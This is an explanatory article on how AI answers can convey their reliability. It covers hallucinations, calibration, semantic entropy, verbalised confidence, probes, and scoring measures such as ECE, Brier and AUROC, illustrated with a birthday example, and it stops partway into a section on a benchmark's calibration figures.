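# Communicating uncertainty in AI answers through interface design and model training

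## What an AI answer could tell its reader about its own reliability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write in much the same fluent prose whether their answers are right or wrong. Uncertainty communication is the attempt to show readers how far they can rely on an answer. The signal may be a percentage, a word such as "probably", a highlighted phrase, a link to a source or a plain refusal to answer. Designers can add some of these signals when the answer is displayed, while others depend on the developer's much earlier choices about training data and how to train the model.

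Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the birthday of a little-known computer scientist. It could reply "10 September" or "10 September, 70% sure", give the date with a link to a web page, or say "I don't know".

The reader can't tell whether a bare date reflects a biography that appeared many times in the training data or is a blind guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Adding "70% sure" gives the reader enough for a pub quiz, but probably not for engraving a plaque. One answer also doesn't show whether the system's percentages are reliable, and the figure doesn't show where the doubt comes from. A link gives no probability, but the reader can open it and check within a minute whether the page has that date for the right person, though the page itself can be wrong. "I don't know" avoids giving the reader a false date, but it also withholds any partial knowledge the model had. A vaguer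 answer can sometimes convey that knowledge. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), for example, contrasts "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn".

In May 2025 they also asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who is one of them, and requested a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

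A birthday is a convenient example because it has one right answer. Most requests are less clear-cut. *From Calibration to Collaboration* (Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) cites a count in which factual questions made up only 6.3% of the queries in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

### How a guess comes to read like a fact

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random, weighted by probability, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities come first from pretraining, in which the developer adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. As OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains, that text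 provides only examples of fluent language, without labels marking statements as true or false.

A model can learn the form of a sentence without learning the fact that belongs in it. Sentences with "she was born on" followed by a date are common in training data, but a particular scientist's birthday may appear once or never, and it can't be predicted from other people's birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove for a simplified setting that a model fresh from pretraining will make up facts at a rate of at least roughly the share of training facts that occur exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, since those appear many times in the data.

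Suppose one model puts 95% of its probability on 10 September and another spreads its probability evenly over fifty dates. If 10 September is correct, we can say loosely that the first model "knows" the date, while the second is guessing. Both print a single date in the same grammar and tone, because picking a token discards the probabilities behind it. A polished answer is therefore not evidence that the model knows the date. Later training can teach a model to hedge, and its wording may then be informative, but only to the extent that the hedges follow those probabilities.

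### The basic terms

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact, such as each of DeepSeek-V3's three dates. OpenAI applies the word to any plausible but false statement. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reserves it for confident errors, so a wrong date openly offered as a guess counts as a hypothesis. A model can reduce hallucinations in either sense by knowing more or by declining to answer more often, but expressing its uncertainty honestly reduces them only in the narrower sense.

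Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". OpenAI published figures for two of its older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The model o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of abstention, but it suggests that a model can avoid many errors by abstaining while giving only slightly fewer right answers. Most tests still reward guessing, because they score an abstention as a wrong answer.

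Confidence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the system assigns to its answer being correct, so "70% sure" means a confidence of 0.7. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a perfectly calibrated system gives a hundred birthdays at 70% confidence, seventy are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. A system can have either without the other. Yona and colleagues describe a system that attaches 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reader find the forty wrong birthdays among a hundred. A system that gave 0.95 to every right date and 0.85 to every wrong one would separate them perfectly but be poorly calibrated, because it would badly overstate the chances of the wrong dates being correct.

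Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model does not know, so more or better information could reduce it. A birth record, for example, would settle the birthday. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the question, so more knowledge would not remove it. The usual example is the toss of a fair coin. Devic and colleagues give a medical example in which two patients have identical symptoms, but one has the flu and the other has an allergy.

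The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict its fall better than chance, so uncertainty about the same toss can be aleatoric in one analysis and epistemic in another. In practice, a reader needs to know whether any available information would reduce the uncertainty. Research has mostly focused on epistemic uncertainty. Of the 22 benchmarks that Devic and colleagues examined in work on measuring uncertainty in language models, only one contained aleatoric uncertainty by design.

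Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, as when an editor prints the invented birthday. Underreliance is rejecting an answer that is right, as when the editor strikes out a correct date because "70% sure" sounded weak. A warning on every answer may well reduce overreliance but increase underreliance.

### How likely, why, and what to check

Someone who doubts a date in an AI answer may want to know how likely it is to be right, why the system is unsure, and what to check. A confidence figure addresses only the likelihood. A figure of 0.5 could reflect a birthday missing from the training data or a question that fits two people. Asked when "Curie" was born, a model may reliably know the birth dates of both Marie and Pierre and still vary its reply. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) notes that, in general, a model can know the answer and yet produce several valid responses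 because the question is ambiguous. A missing birthday calls for a search, while an ambiguous name requires the user to say which person they meant.

Yona and colleagues argue that a single confidence score is not enough, and that the wording should reflect the source of the doubt. A reader who sees "It depends on what you meant by X" can clarify the question, while one who sees "I do not recall X" can look it up elsewhere. They also suggest marking the specific claims that are in doubt. If only the date in a page of biography is uncertain, flagging it spares the reader from checking the rest.

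A reply that covers all of this might say: "It's probably 10 September, but only one page gives the date, and another researcher has the same name. The university's staff page would settle it." However, the model also generates its explanation of the doubt, and it can invent a reason as easily as a date. Yona and colleagues warn that models may learn to imitate honest hedging by following simple rules, such as hedging whenever a rare name appears, without the hedges reflecting their internal state.

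### Where a measure can act, and who can use it

There are seven places between the training data and the screen where different parties can intervene. The model developer trains the model and holds its parameters. An application builder writes software around the model, often with access only through an API, which takes in text and returns text. A deploying organisation, such as a library, offers the application to its visitors, and the user reads the output.

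| Point of intervention | What it could mean for the birthday | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Add pages with the date, filter out pages with false ones | Model developer |
| Model size | Build a model that retains more rare facts | Model developer; others can only choose among existing models |
| Training | Teach the model to express doubt or decline | Model developer; application builder where the API allows further training |
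| Answer rule | Show the date only above a chosen confidence | Model developer, application builder; the deploying organisation can set the level |
| Wording | "Probably 10 September", "70% sure" | Model developer through training, application builder through instructions, user by asking |
| Display | Source link, highlighted date, warning | Application builder, or the developer in its own chatbot |
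| Human review | A librarian checks doubtful dates before release | Deploying organisation |

Wording and display are interaction-level measures, which change how an answer is presented or what accompanies it when the user reads it. Data, model size, training and human review are upstream measures, which take effect before the answer reaches the user. The answer rule falls between the two because it determines whether there is a date to word or display.

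Upstream measures address the cause of epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English that encounters a language with little written material, where more multilingual data would reduce the uncertainty. These measures cannot remove all of it, because some facts, such as certain people's birthdays, are not on any public page, and neither a larger model nor a web search will find them.

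Application builders often cannot get token probabilities through an API, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Those probabilities would show whether the model favoured one date or spread its probability over many. Builders can instead ask the model to state its confidence, or request several answers and compare them, though some methods cost 2 to 20 times as much as an ordinary answer, or more, by the survey's estimate. A user can do a crude version of the comparison by asking again in a fresh conversation, which would have exposed DeepSeek-V3's guess at the second attempt.

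Interventions at different points also affect one another. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to its tasks, can worsen the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, and they call for research on how these interventions interact. If a library bases a rule on one model's confidence, the rule, however careful, may stop working as intended after the developer's next update.

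### Four links from the model to the decision

A signal of reliability helps only if the model has information about how reliable its answer is, the output reports that information, and the reader understands it and acts on it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in those answers, in experiments with 301 participants. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated the probability that the answer was right, without seeing the model's own confidence. Discrimination was scored as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75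 and 0.78, while people who read the default explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. These models are now old, so the exact figures are out of date.

The models, then, had a fair amount of information about their own reliability, but most of it never reached the reader. Much of it seems to have been lost when the models wrote their answers. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem more generally, in that models appear to maintain internal signals of uncertainty but often fail to convey them. DeepSeek-V3's birthday answers fit this description, since the dates varied across three attempts, which suggests the model was guessing, but no single reply indicated this.

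Readers made reasonably good use of stated confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", participants' estimates of how likely an answer was to be correct rose and fell with the wording. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the model's measured confidence, and in these cases participants separated right from wrong answers better than with the default text. This selection simulates honest wording but is not a live trial of it. Longer explanations, however, raised trust without making people any better at spotting errors.

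A model may be highly confident in a wrong date, repeat it at every attempt, and use wording that faithfully reflects its confidence. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes", and only giving the model more knowledge can remove them. A reader can still catch one by checking the date elsewhere.

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording of answers to the model's confidence improved participants' judgement of the model but did not help them answer more accurately. In the multiple-choice tasks, participants picked an answer after reading the model's, and they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, whereas the model's answer was right in 39%. Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so even when a warning was well founded, they had no better answer to switch to.

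## Getting an estimate of confidence from the model

An application that shows "70% sure" beside a birthday needs a way to estimate that number. It can read the probabilities that the model gave to the words of its answer, or ask the model how sure it is. It can also ask the same question several times and check whether the dates agree. Anyone with access to the model's internal computations can train a small classifier on them to estimate confidence. These methods differ widely in the resources they need, and they often give different estimates for the same answer.

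### Token probabilities

Software can estimate confidence with the least extra computation by multiplying the probabilities that the model already computes for each token in its answer. If the model writes "10 September" as two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.4. This takes no training and no extra call to the model, but the API has to return the probabilities.

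Multiplying token probabilities penalises long answers. Three tokens at 0.9 each give 0.73 and ten give 0.35, although every token was equally probable. Many methods therefore use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in both cases. Others compare each token with its alternatives. If the model gave "10" a probability of 0.5 and "3" a probability of 0.45, it was almost as likely to write a different date. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, requested the five most likely candidates for each token from several models, but GPT-5.4 returned only one, so they could not make this comparison for that model.

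Wording is a bigger problem than length. A token probability applies to one string of words, but the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle. The score based on token probabilities was 0.82 for "Concave" and 0.59 for "Concave lens", although both are right. The wrong answer "Convex" also scored 0.59.

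### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Semantic entropy compares the meanings of several answers rather than their wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They aimed to detect what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. Chauhan (2026) notes in *DECK*, a classification of hallucinations by the kind of method that could detect them, that Farquhar and colleagues set aside errors that a model repeats, such as common misconceptions.

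The software first puts the same question to the model several times, with random token choice switched on. It then sorts the answers into groups that share a meaning. A common way to do this is to have a second, smaller model judge whether each of two answers follows from the other, and to group them if both do. The last step computes the entropy over the groups:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + …)

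Here *p*₁ is the share of answers in the first group, *p*₂ the share in the second, and so on. Suppose ten answers to the birthday question come out like this:

| Date | Wordings | Answers | Share *p* | −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | "10 September" (twice), "September 10" (twice), "the 10th of September", "She was born on 10 September" | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| 3 July | "3 July" (three times) | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
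| 15 June | "15 June" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The last column adds up to 0.90. Ten answers with the same date would give 0, and ten different dates would give ln 10, or 2.30. The model's answers favour September but still show a fair amount of uncertainty.

Without the grouping, the same ten answers form six different strings, with an entropy of 1.70, and the model looks much less certain than it is. The most frequent string is also "3 July". Samples appear roughly in proportion to their probability, so a token-probability score would probably rank "3 July" first too, at about 0.3 compared with about 0.2 for "10 September", even though the model gives the September date twice as often.

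The entropy of 0.90 describes the model's uncertainty about the question, not the probability that 10 September is right. Self-consistency, a simpler measure, is the share of samples that give the most common answer, here 0.6. That looks like a confidence score, but a developer still has to check it against known answers before presenting it as one.

The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. Some methods measure the overall similarity of two texts instead of using a second model's judgement, and may well count "10 September" and "11 September" as the same answer. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that need only the model's text. Methods that judged whether answers support or contradict each other generally did better than those based on overall similarity. Wang and Zhang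 suggest this is because two answers can be close in general meaning and still conflict on a date or a name.

When all the samples land in one group, the entropy is zero, whether or not the shared answer is right. Pawar and colleagues measured how often this happened among hallucinated answers in seven datasets. The figure ranged from 39% for a set of ambiguous questions to 99% for summaries of financial texts. Some of the 99% may be the fault of the grouping, which relied on overall similarity, since two long summaries can differ in one crucial figure and still look alike. With GPT-5.4, a variant that keeps degrees of similarity instead of forming groups had a discrimination score of 0.75 on the summaries, against 0.49 for standard semantic entropy. (This is the score from the Steyvers experiments, known as AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance.)

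Token probabilities can help where the samples all agree. In six of the seven datasets, they showed more uncertainty for the typical wrong answer than for the typical right one. But depending on the dataset, between 21% and 56% of the wrong answers looked more certain than the median right one.

### Asking the model

Verbalised confidence requires only text. A developer can ask the model for an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the same reply, or show the model its answer in a second call and ask how likely it is to be right.

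Kadavath and colleagues used an early version of the second approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) and found that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers. Their score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when judging a proposed answer. The software always reads the probability of the same word, so it no longer matters that a date can be written in many ways. This method needs token probabilities, but later studies often ask the model to write down a probability instead.

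The way a model is asked for its confidence affects the quality of the estimate. Wang and Zhang tested several prompts on four models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, with three sets of open-ended questions. When the model reasoned, answered and then gave a number, its stated confidence had an average discrimination score of 0.72. The average rose to 0.77 when the prompt asked for several candidate answers plus "none of the above", with probabilities adding up to 1, perhaps because this makes the model compare alternatives. Confidence inferred from the model's hedging words scored lowest, at 0.70. Asking five times and averaging the confidence raised all of these scores, to between 0.79 and 0.83. Semantic entropy, also with five samples, averaged 0.76.

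A model produces its confidence figure the same way it produces the rest of its text, so the number may reflect a habit of wording. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on factual and mathematical questions. Of 15,000 confidence figures, 13,121 were 90 or higher. The models could then answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. Under those rules, answering has a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had given at least 90% confidence.

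A third prompt asked for one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". The labels barely tracked the percentages, with a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 would mean both put the questions in the same order. Model size probably matters here. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* finds that larger models' confidence figures change less when the request is reworded.

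### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, the numbers each layer of the network computes as it processes text. Ghosh and colleagues built theirs by giving a model a question and recording its activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything. They then sampled ten answers, computed the semantic entropy and labelled the question "inconsistent" if the entropy was above the median for that model and dataset. They did this for 500 questions in each dataset. They used 60% of the questions to train a logistic regression classifier to predict the label from the activations, and kept the rest for calibration and testing.

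Once trained, a probe of this kind produces its estimate in a single pass, before the model writes anything. This is the appeal of the semantic entropy probes that Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as a way to get much the same signal with less computation. The builder needs labelled questions to train the probe and access to the model's activations, which generally requires an openly available model or being the model's developer.

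The probes predicted disagreement among the samples fairly well, with average peak scores of 0.88 on factual questions and 0.79 on mathematical ones, but it is less clear what they had learned. Ghosh and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the words of the question. In nine of eleven factual tests, the probe at the earliest layer where it worked did no better than this classifier. Such a probe may have learned that questions about obscure people tend to go wrong, which is useful but doesn't measure the model's uncertainty about a particular person. Because the labels came from disagreement, the probe also shares the weakness of semantic entropy and learns to treat a repeated error as a safe answer. Labels based on correctness would avoid this, but someone would have to check the answers first.

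A model's activations may contain information that its stated confidence leaves out. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 finding by Miao and Ungar that activations encode both the model's calibration and the confidence it will state, but in unrelated directions.

### The September 2026 analysis

Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence was much better in two newer and stronger models, DeepSeek Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, than in the small Qwen models. They asked both models the same 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions. Each model answered each question and stated its confidence, then judged that answer in a second call (a written version of P(True)), and then answered the question three more times. The agreement score was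 the share of those three answers that matched the original.

After the researchers had dropped one question with a disputed answer, the origin of French fries, the discrimination scores were as follows.

| Signal | Calls | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 1 | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence stated in a second call | 2 | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 4 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
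| Average of stated confidence and agreement | 4 | 0.973 | 0.926 |

The single call is competitive with all the more expensive methods. But DeepSeek Flash made only nine errors and Sonnet 5 only eight, so the small gaps in the table mean little, and the study found no statistically reliable gain from the averaging. The comparison is also slightly unfair to sampling, because three extra answers allow only four possible agreement scores, and the software matched answers by their text and a list of accepted aliases without grouping them by meaning.

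More samples would not have solved the bigger problem, which is that the models repeated some of their mistakes. All three extra answers agreed with the original answer in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Sonnet 5's eight. Anyone who took agreement as proof would have accepted all six, including wrong claims about a boxer and the origin of the ambulance. Stated confidence did better on these errors. DeepSeek Flash could only have reached 0.956 if it gave its repeated errors, on average, less confidence than most of its right answers.

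Meyer and colleagues also kept the answers fixed and changed only the request for confidence. One new prompt, a paraphrase, asked for the probability of being right on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked for the probability of being wrong, which they subtracted from one. Confidence differed from the original second-call figure by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. If an application showed only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, changing the prompt alone would have reversed its decision on 4% to 9% of the questions. The paraphrase also had an unpredictable effect on discrimination, improving it for DeepSeek Flash and worsening it for Sonnet 5. A developer who picks a threshold therefore has to keep the prompt it was tested with.

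Automatic marking also counted several right answers as wrong, such as "Hazell" where the answer key had "James Hazell". Checking by hand raised the measured accuracy from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet 5. A confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence, and with so few real errors, a handful of these can change the conclusion about a method.

Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite ranking. On 842 questions where they had all three signals, agreement among ten samples had about twice the sorting power of stated confidence, and the probe fell in between. Agreement also took about ten times as much computation as stated confidence. The most likely explanation for the opposite ranking is that the studies used different models. When a 7-billion-parameter model gives its confidence as "95" for almost every answer, users can't use that number to sort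 the answers. But the questions differed too. The Qwen models got only about 28% of those 842 right, while both of Meyer's models got more than 90% right. On the evidence so far, a developer can't assume that either ranking will hold for a new model and has to test both signals on it.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models generate long reasoning before they answer, so every extra sample takes a lot of compute. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra samples improve confidence estimates enough to justify that compute. They used three openly available models (gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B) and 17 sets of questions.

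| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence, averaged | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both, equally weighted | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

Combining both signals with two samples worked better than using either signal alone with eight. The correlation between the signals was lowest with few samples, which is also when combining them helped most, so they seem to capture different information at that stage. The exact weighting made little difference.

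This is in tension with the Meyer result, where averaging brought no reliable gain. Del and colleagues had thousands of questions and many more errors, so their result deserves more weight for models of this kind. It may not apply to models whose stated confidence is already above 0.9, where agreement can add little.

They also compared asking for confidence along with the answer and asking for it in a separate pass over the whole chain of reasoning. The separate pass took more computation but gave no consistent advantage. Instructing the model to judge its confidence by the hedging language in its reasoning gave the worst results in all three subject areas.

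### Long answers

Confidence estimates have to cover individual claims, because a single figure for a page-long biography would not show that the model had invented the person's birthday and got the other facts right.

In repeated sampling, the software breaks the page into separate claims, such as "She was born on 10 September". It then has the model write the page again several times and counts how many of the new versions support each claim. If nine of ten new versions name the same university as the original but only two give the same birthday, the claims score 0.9 and 0.2. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found that this simple method did as well as or better than more complex ones, and that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. *IUQ* (2026) uses the same count but also raises the uncertainty of claims that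 follow a doubtful one, because an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in the text.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version of semantic entropy adapted for this purpose, in which software sorts 25 new answers by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither. The entropy over those three groups measures only how much the answers disagree with each other, so it would be zero whether all 25 confirmed the birthday or all 25 contradicted it. Counting the answers in each group would distinguish the two cases.

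A model can also verbalise its confidence in each claim separately. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write five claims about each of 20 people and give its confidence in every claim. Sonnet 5 then checked the claims against Wikipedia without seeing the confidence figures. The researchers reviewed the 20 claims it marked as contradicted and overturned 15 of those verdicts. This left 83 supported claims, five false ones and 12 that Wikipedia did not settle. Mean confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the false ones, a gap that a reader would hardly notice, and one of the false claims had a confidence of at least 0.90. Five errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that asking for confidence in every claim doesn't guarantee low confidence in the false ones.

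Larger tests are not encouraging either. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) scored long answers by line and by single fact. Confidence worked reasonably well for whole lines, but for single facts many models had discrimination scores between 0.45 and 0.7, and the low end of that range is no better than chance. Developers can also train a model to attach a confidence level to each claim as it writes, which is the approach in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026).

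### What each method needs, and the error they all miss

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) sorts methods for estimating confidence by the access they need and the number of calls they make. The table sorts the methods above in the same way and lists how each usually fails.

| Method | Access and training | Calls per answer | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities; no training | 1 | Splits one fact among its wordings; can be high for a fluent error |
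| Confidence stated with the answer | Text only; no training | 1 | Often stuck near the maximum in small models; changes with the prompt |
| Confidence stated afterwards | Text only, or token probabilities for the original P(True); no training | 2 | Changes with the prompt; better for some models than others |
| Repeated sampling, including semantic entropy | Text only, plus a way to group answers; no training | Usually 5 to 10, up to 25 for claims | Treats a repeated error as certainty |
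| Stated confidence combined with agreement | Text only; no training | 2 or more | Gain not reliable for every model |
| Probe | Activations; training on labelled questions | 1 | May learn which questions are hard, not whether this answer is right |

None of these methods reliably detects an error that the model makes consistently, which Yona and colleagues call an "honest mistake". If the model has learned a wrong birthday from a much-copied web page, all the signals can suggest that the answer is right, because they come from the same model. Chauhan calls such errors "entrenched". He also tested questions that have no answer, for which models often confidently invent the same answer each time. Across Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, no method based on token probabilities or repeated answers scored above 0.59. A probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B did no better than chance, though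 a middle layer retained a weak signal.

Rephrasing the question exposes some repeated errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers that become right under an equivalent phrasing, which shows that the model had the knowledge, from those that recur however the question is phrased. It calls the recurring errors confabulations, the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that vary. Catching the recurring errors requires a check from outside the model. Chauhan suggests using a second model from a different developer, which may catch the wrong birthday if it learned the right one. If both models learned the wrong date from the same web page, the second will confirm the mistake.

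## Checking whether the estimate is accurate

To check a confidence signal, a developer runs the system on questions with known answers, marks each reply right or wrong, and compares the marks with the confidence figures. Three scores are commonly used for this comparison. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, and AUROC measures discrimination. The Brier score depends on both, and also on how often the system is right.

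### Three scores for the same hundred answers

Suppose a system answers 100 birthday questions. It gives 60 dates with 90% confidence and gets 48 of them (80%) right. It gives the other 40 with 60% confidence and gets 20 of them (50%) right. It is therefore overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups.

For the ECE, the developer sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the answers:

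ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |accuracyₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

ECE = 0.6 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.4 × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.10

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* and the outcome *y*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

Brier = (1/*N*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Brier = (48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.206

Nearly half of that total comes from the twelve wrong dates at 90%. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means a system gets its best expected score by stating its true belief. The score can therefore also be used as a reward in training.

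AUROC compares every right answer with every wrong one. Here there are 68 right and 32 wrong answers, which makes 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 20 = 960 pairs, and the two are tied in 48 × 12 + 20 × 20 = 976. Ties count half:

AUROC = (960 + ½ × 976) / 2,176 ≈ 0.67

Calibration alone doesn't help a reader choose which answers to check. Suppose a second system gives the same 100 dates but attaches 68% to every one. Its calibration error is 0, because 68% of the dates are right, but its AUROC is 0.5. An editor with time to check 40 dates would find 20 errors by checking the first system's 60% group. With the second system, she would have to pick dates at random and would find about 13.

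The same thing happens with real models. In a small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash's agreement score had an ECE of 0.064, compared with 0.133 for the confidence the model stated in a second call. Agreement also had the better Brier score, at 0.057 compared with 0.132. But the second-call confidence had a much better AUROC. Its problem was underconfidence, since it averaged 78% while 91% of the answers were right. A developer can correct underconfidence afterwards, but can't correct a signal that is poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

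The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If 30 of the 40 dates at 60% had been right, the system would have been underconfident on the dates and overconfident on the other answers, with an ECE of 0.12. But if all 100 answers were put in a single bin, mean confidence and accuracy would both be 78%, and the ECE would be 0. Devic and colleagues recommend a smoothed version of the ECE that avoids fixed bins.

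Sample size matters at least as much. If 48 of the 60 answers in a group are right, the 95% margin of error on the accuracy is about ten points either way, so the ten-point overconfidence in the example could just about be due to chance. With 600 answers, the margin would be about three points.

### Repairing calibration afterwards

Recalibration replaces the system's confidence figures with corrected ones. The developer sets aside some answers marked right or wrong, called held-out data, and uses them to measure how often the system is right at each level of confidence. In the example, the application would show 80% wherever the system gave 90%, and 50% wherever it gave 60%.

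With many different confidence levels, a formula is more practical than a list of replacements. Temperature scaling converts the confidence to log-odds, divides by a number *T* and converts back:

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*

The developer picks the *T* that fits the held-out answers best. Values above 1 pull every figure towards 50%. A *T* of 1.6 lowers 90% to 80% but 60% only to 56%, and no positive *T* could lower 60% to the required 50%. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift all the figures up or down. Multiplying by 0.77 and subtracting 0.31 turns 90% into 80% and 60% into 50%.

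| System | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Errors found in 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60% | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.67 | 20 |
| The same, recalibrated to 80% and 50% | 0 | 0.196 | 0.67 | 20 |
| 68% every time | 0 | 0.218 | 0.50 | about 13 |

Recalibration doesn't change the AUROC because it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. The percentages readers see now match how often the answers are correct, but an editor who checks the least certain dates first finds no more errors than before.

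The correction also holds only for questions like those in the held-out data. Suppose half of the 60 dates given with 90% confidence belong to well-known people, with 29 of 30 right, and half to obscure people, with 19 of 30 right. The corrected figure of 80% is accurate for the whole set, but the true rate is 97% for the well-known people and 63% for the obscure ones. If users then ask mostly about obscure people, the application becomes overconfident again even though the model hasn't changed. The same can happen when an application fitted on English questions is opened to speakers of another language, or when a library tunes it on students' questions and then offers it to local historians.

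Researchers often don't test whether a correction learned from data still works on questions unlike those used to fit it. In the review by Devic and colleagues, only 10 of the 19 methods that learn such a correction came with this test. Devic and colleagues also cite a sepsis classifier from the software company Epic that performed poorly in use, partly because the data it was used on differed from the data it was built on. Clinicians and nurses came to trust it so little that they tried to keep it out of their decisions.

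### How well calibrated are current models?

The most widely quoted figures come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected from nearly 1,000 experts. *Nature* published its peer-reviewed description, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, in January 2026. Each model gives an answer and a confidence figure. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page reports calibration error in percentage points. This error is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so large gaps count for more than in the ECE.

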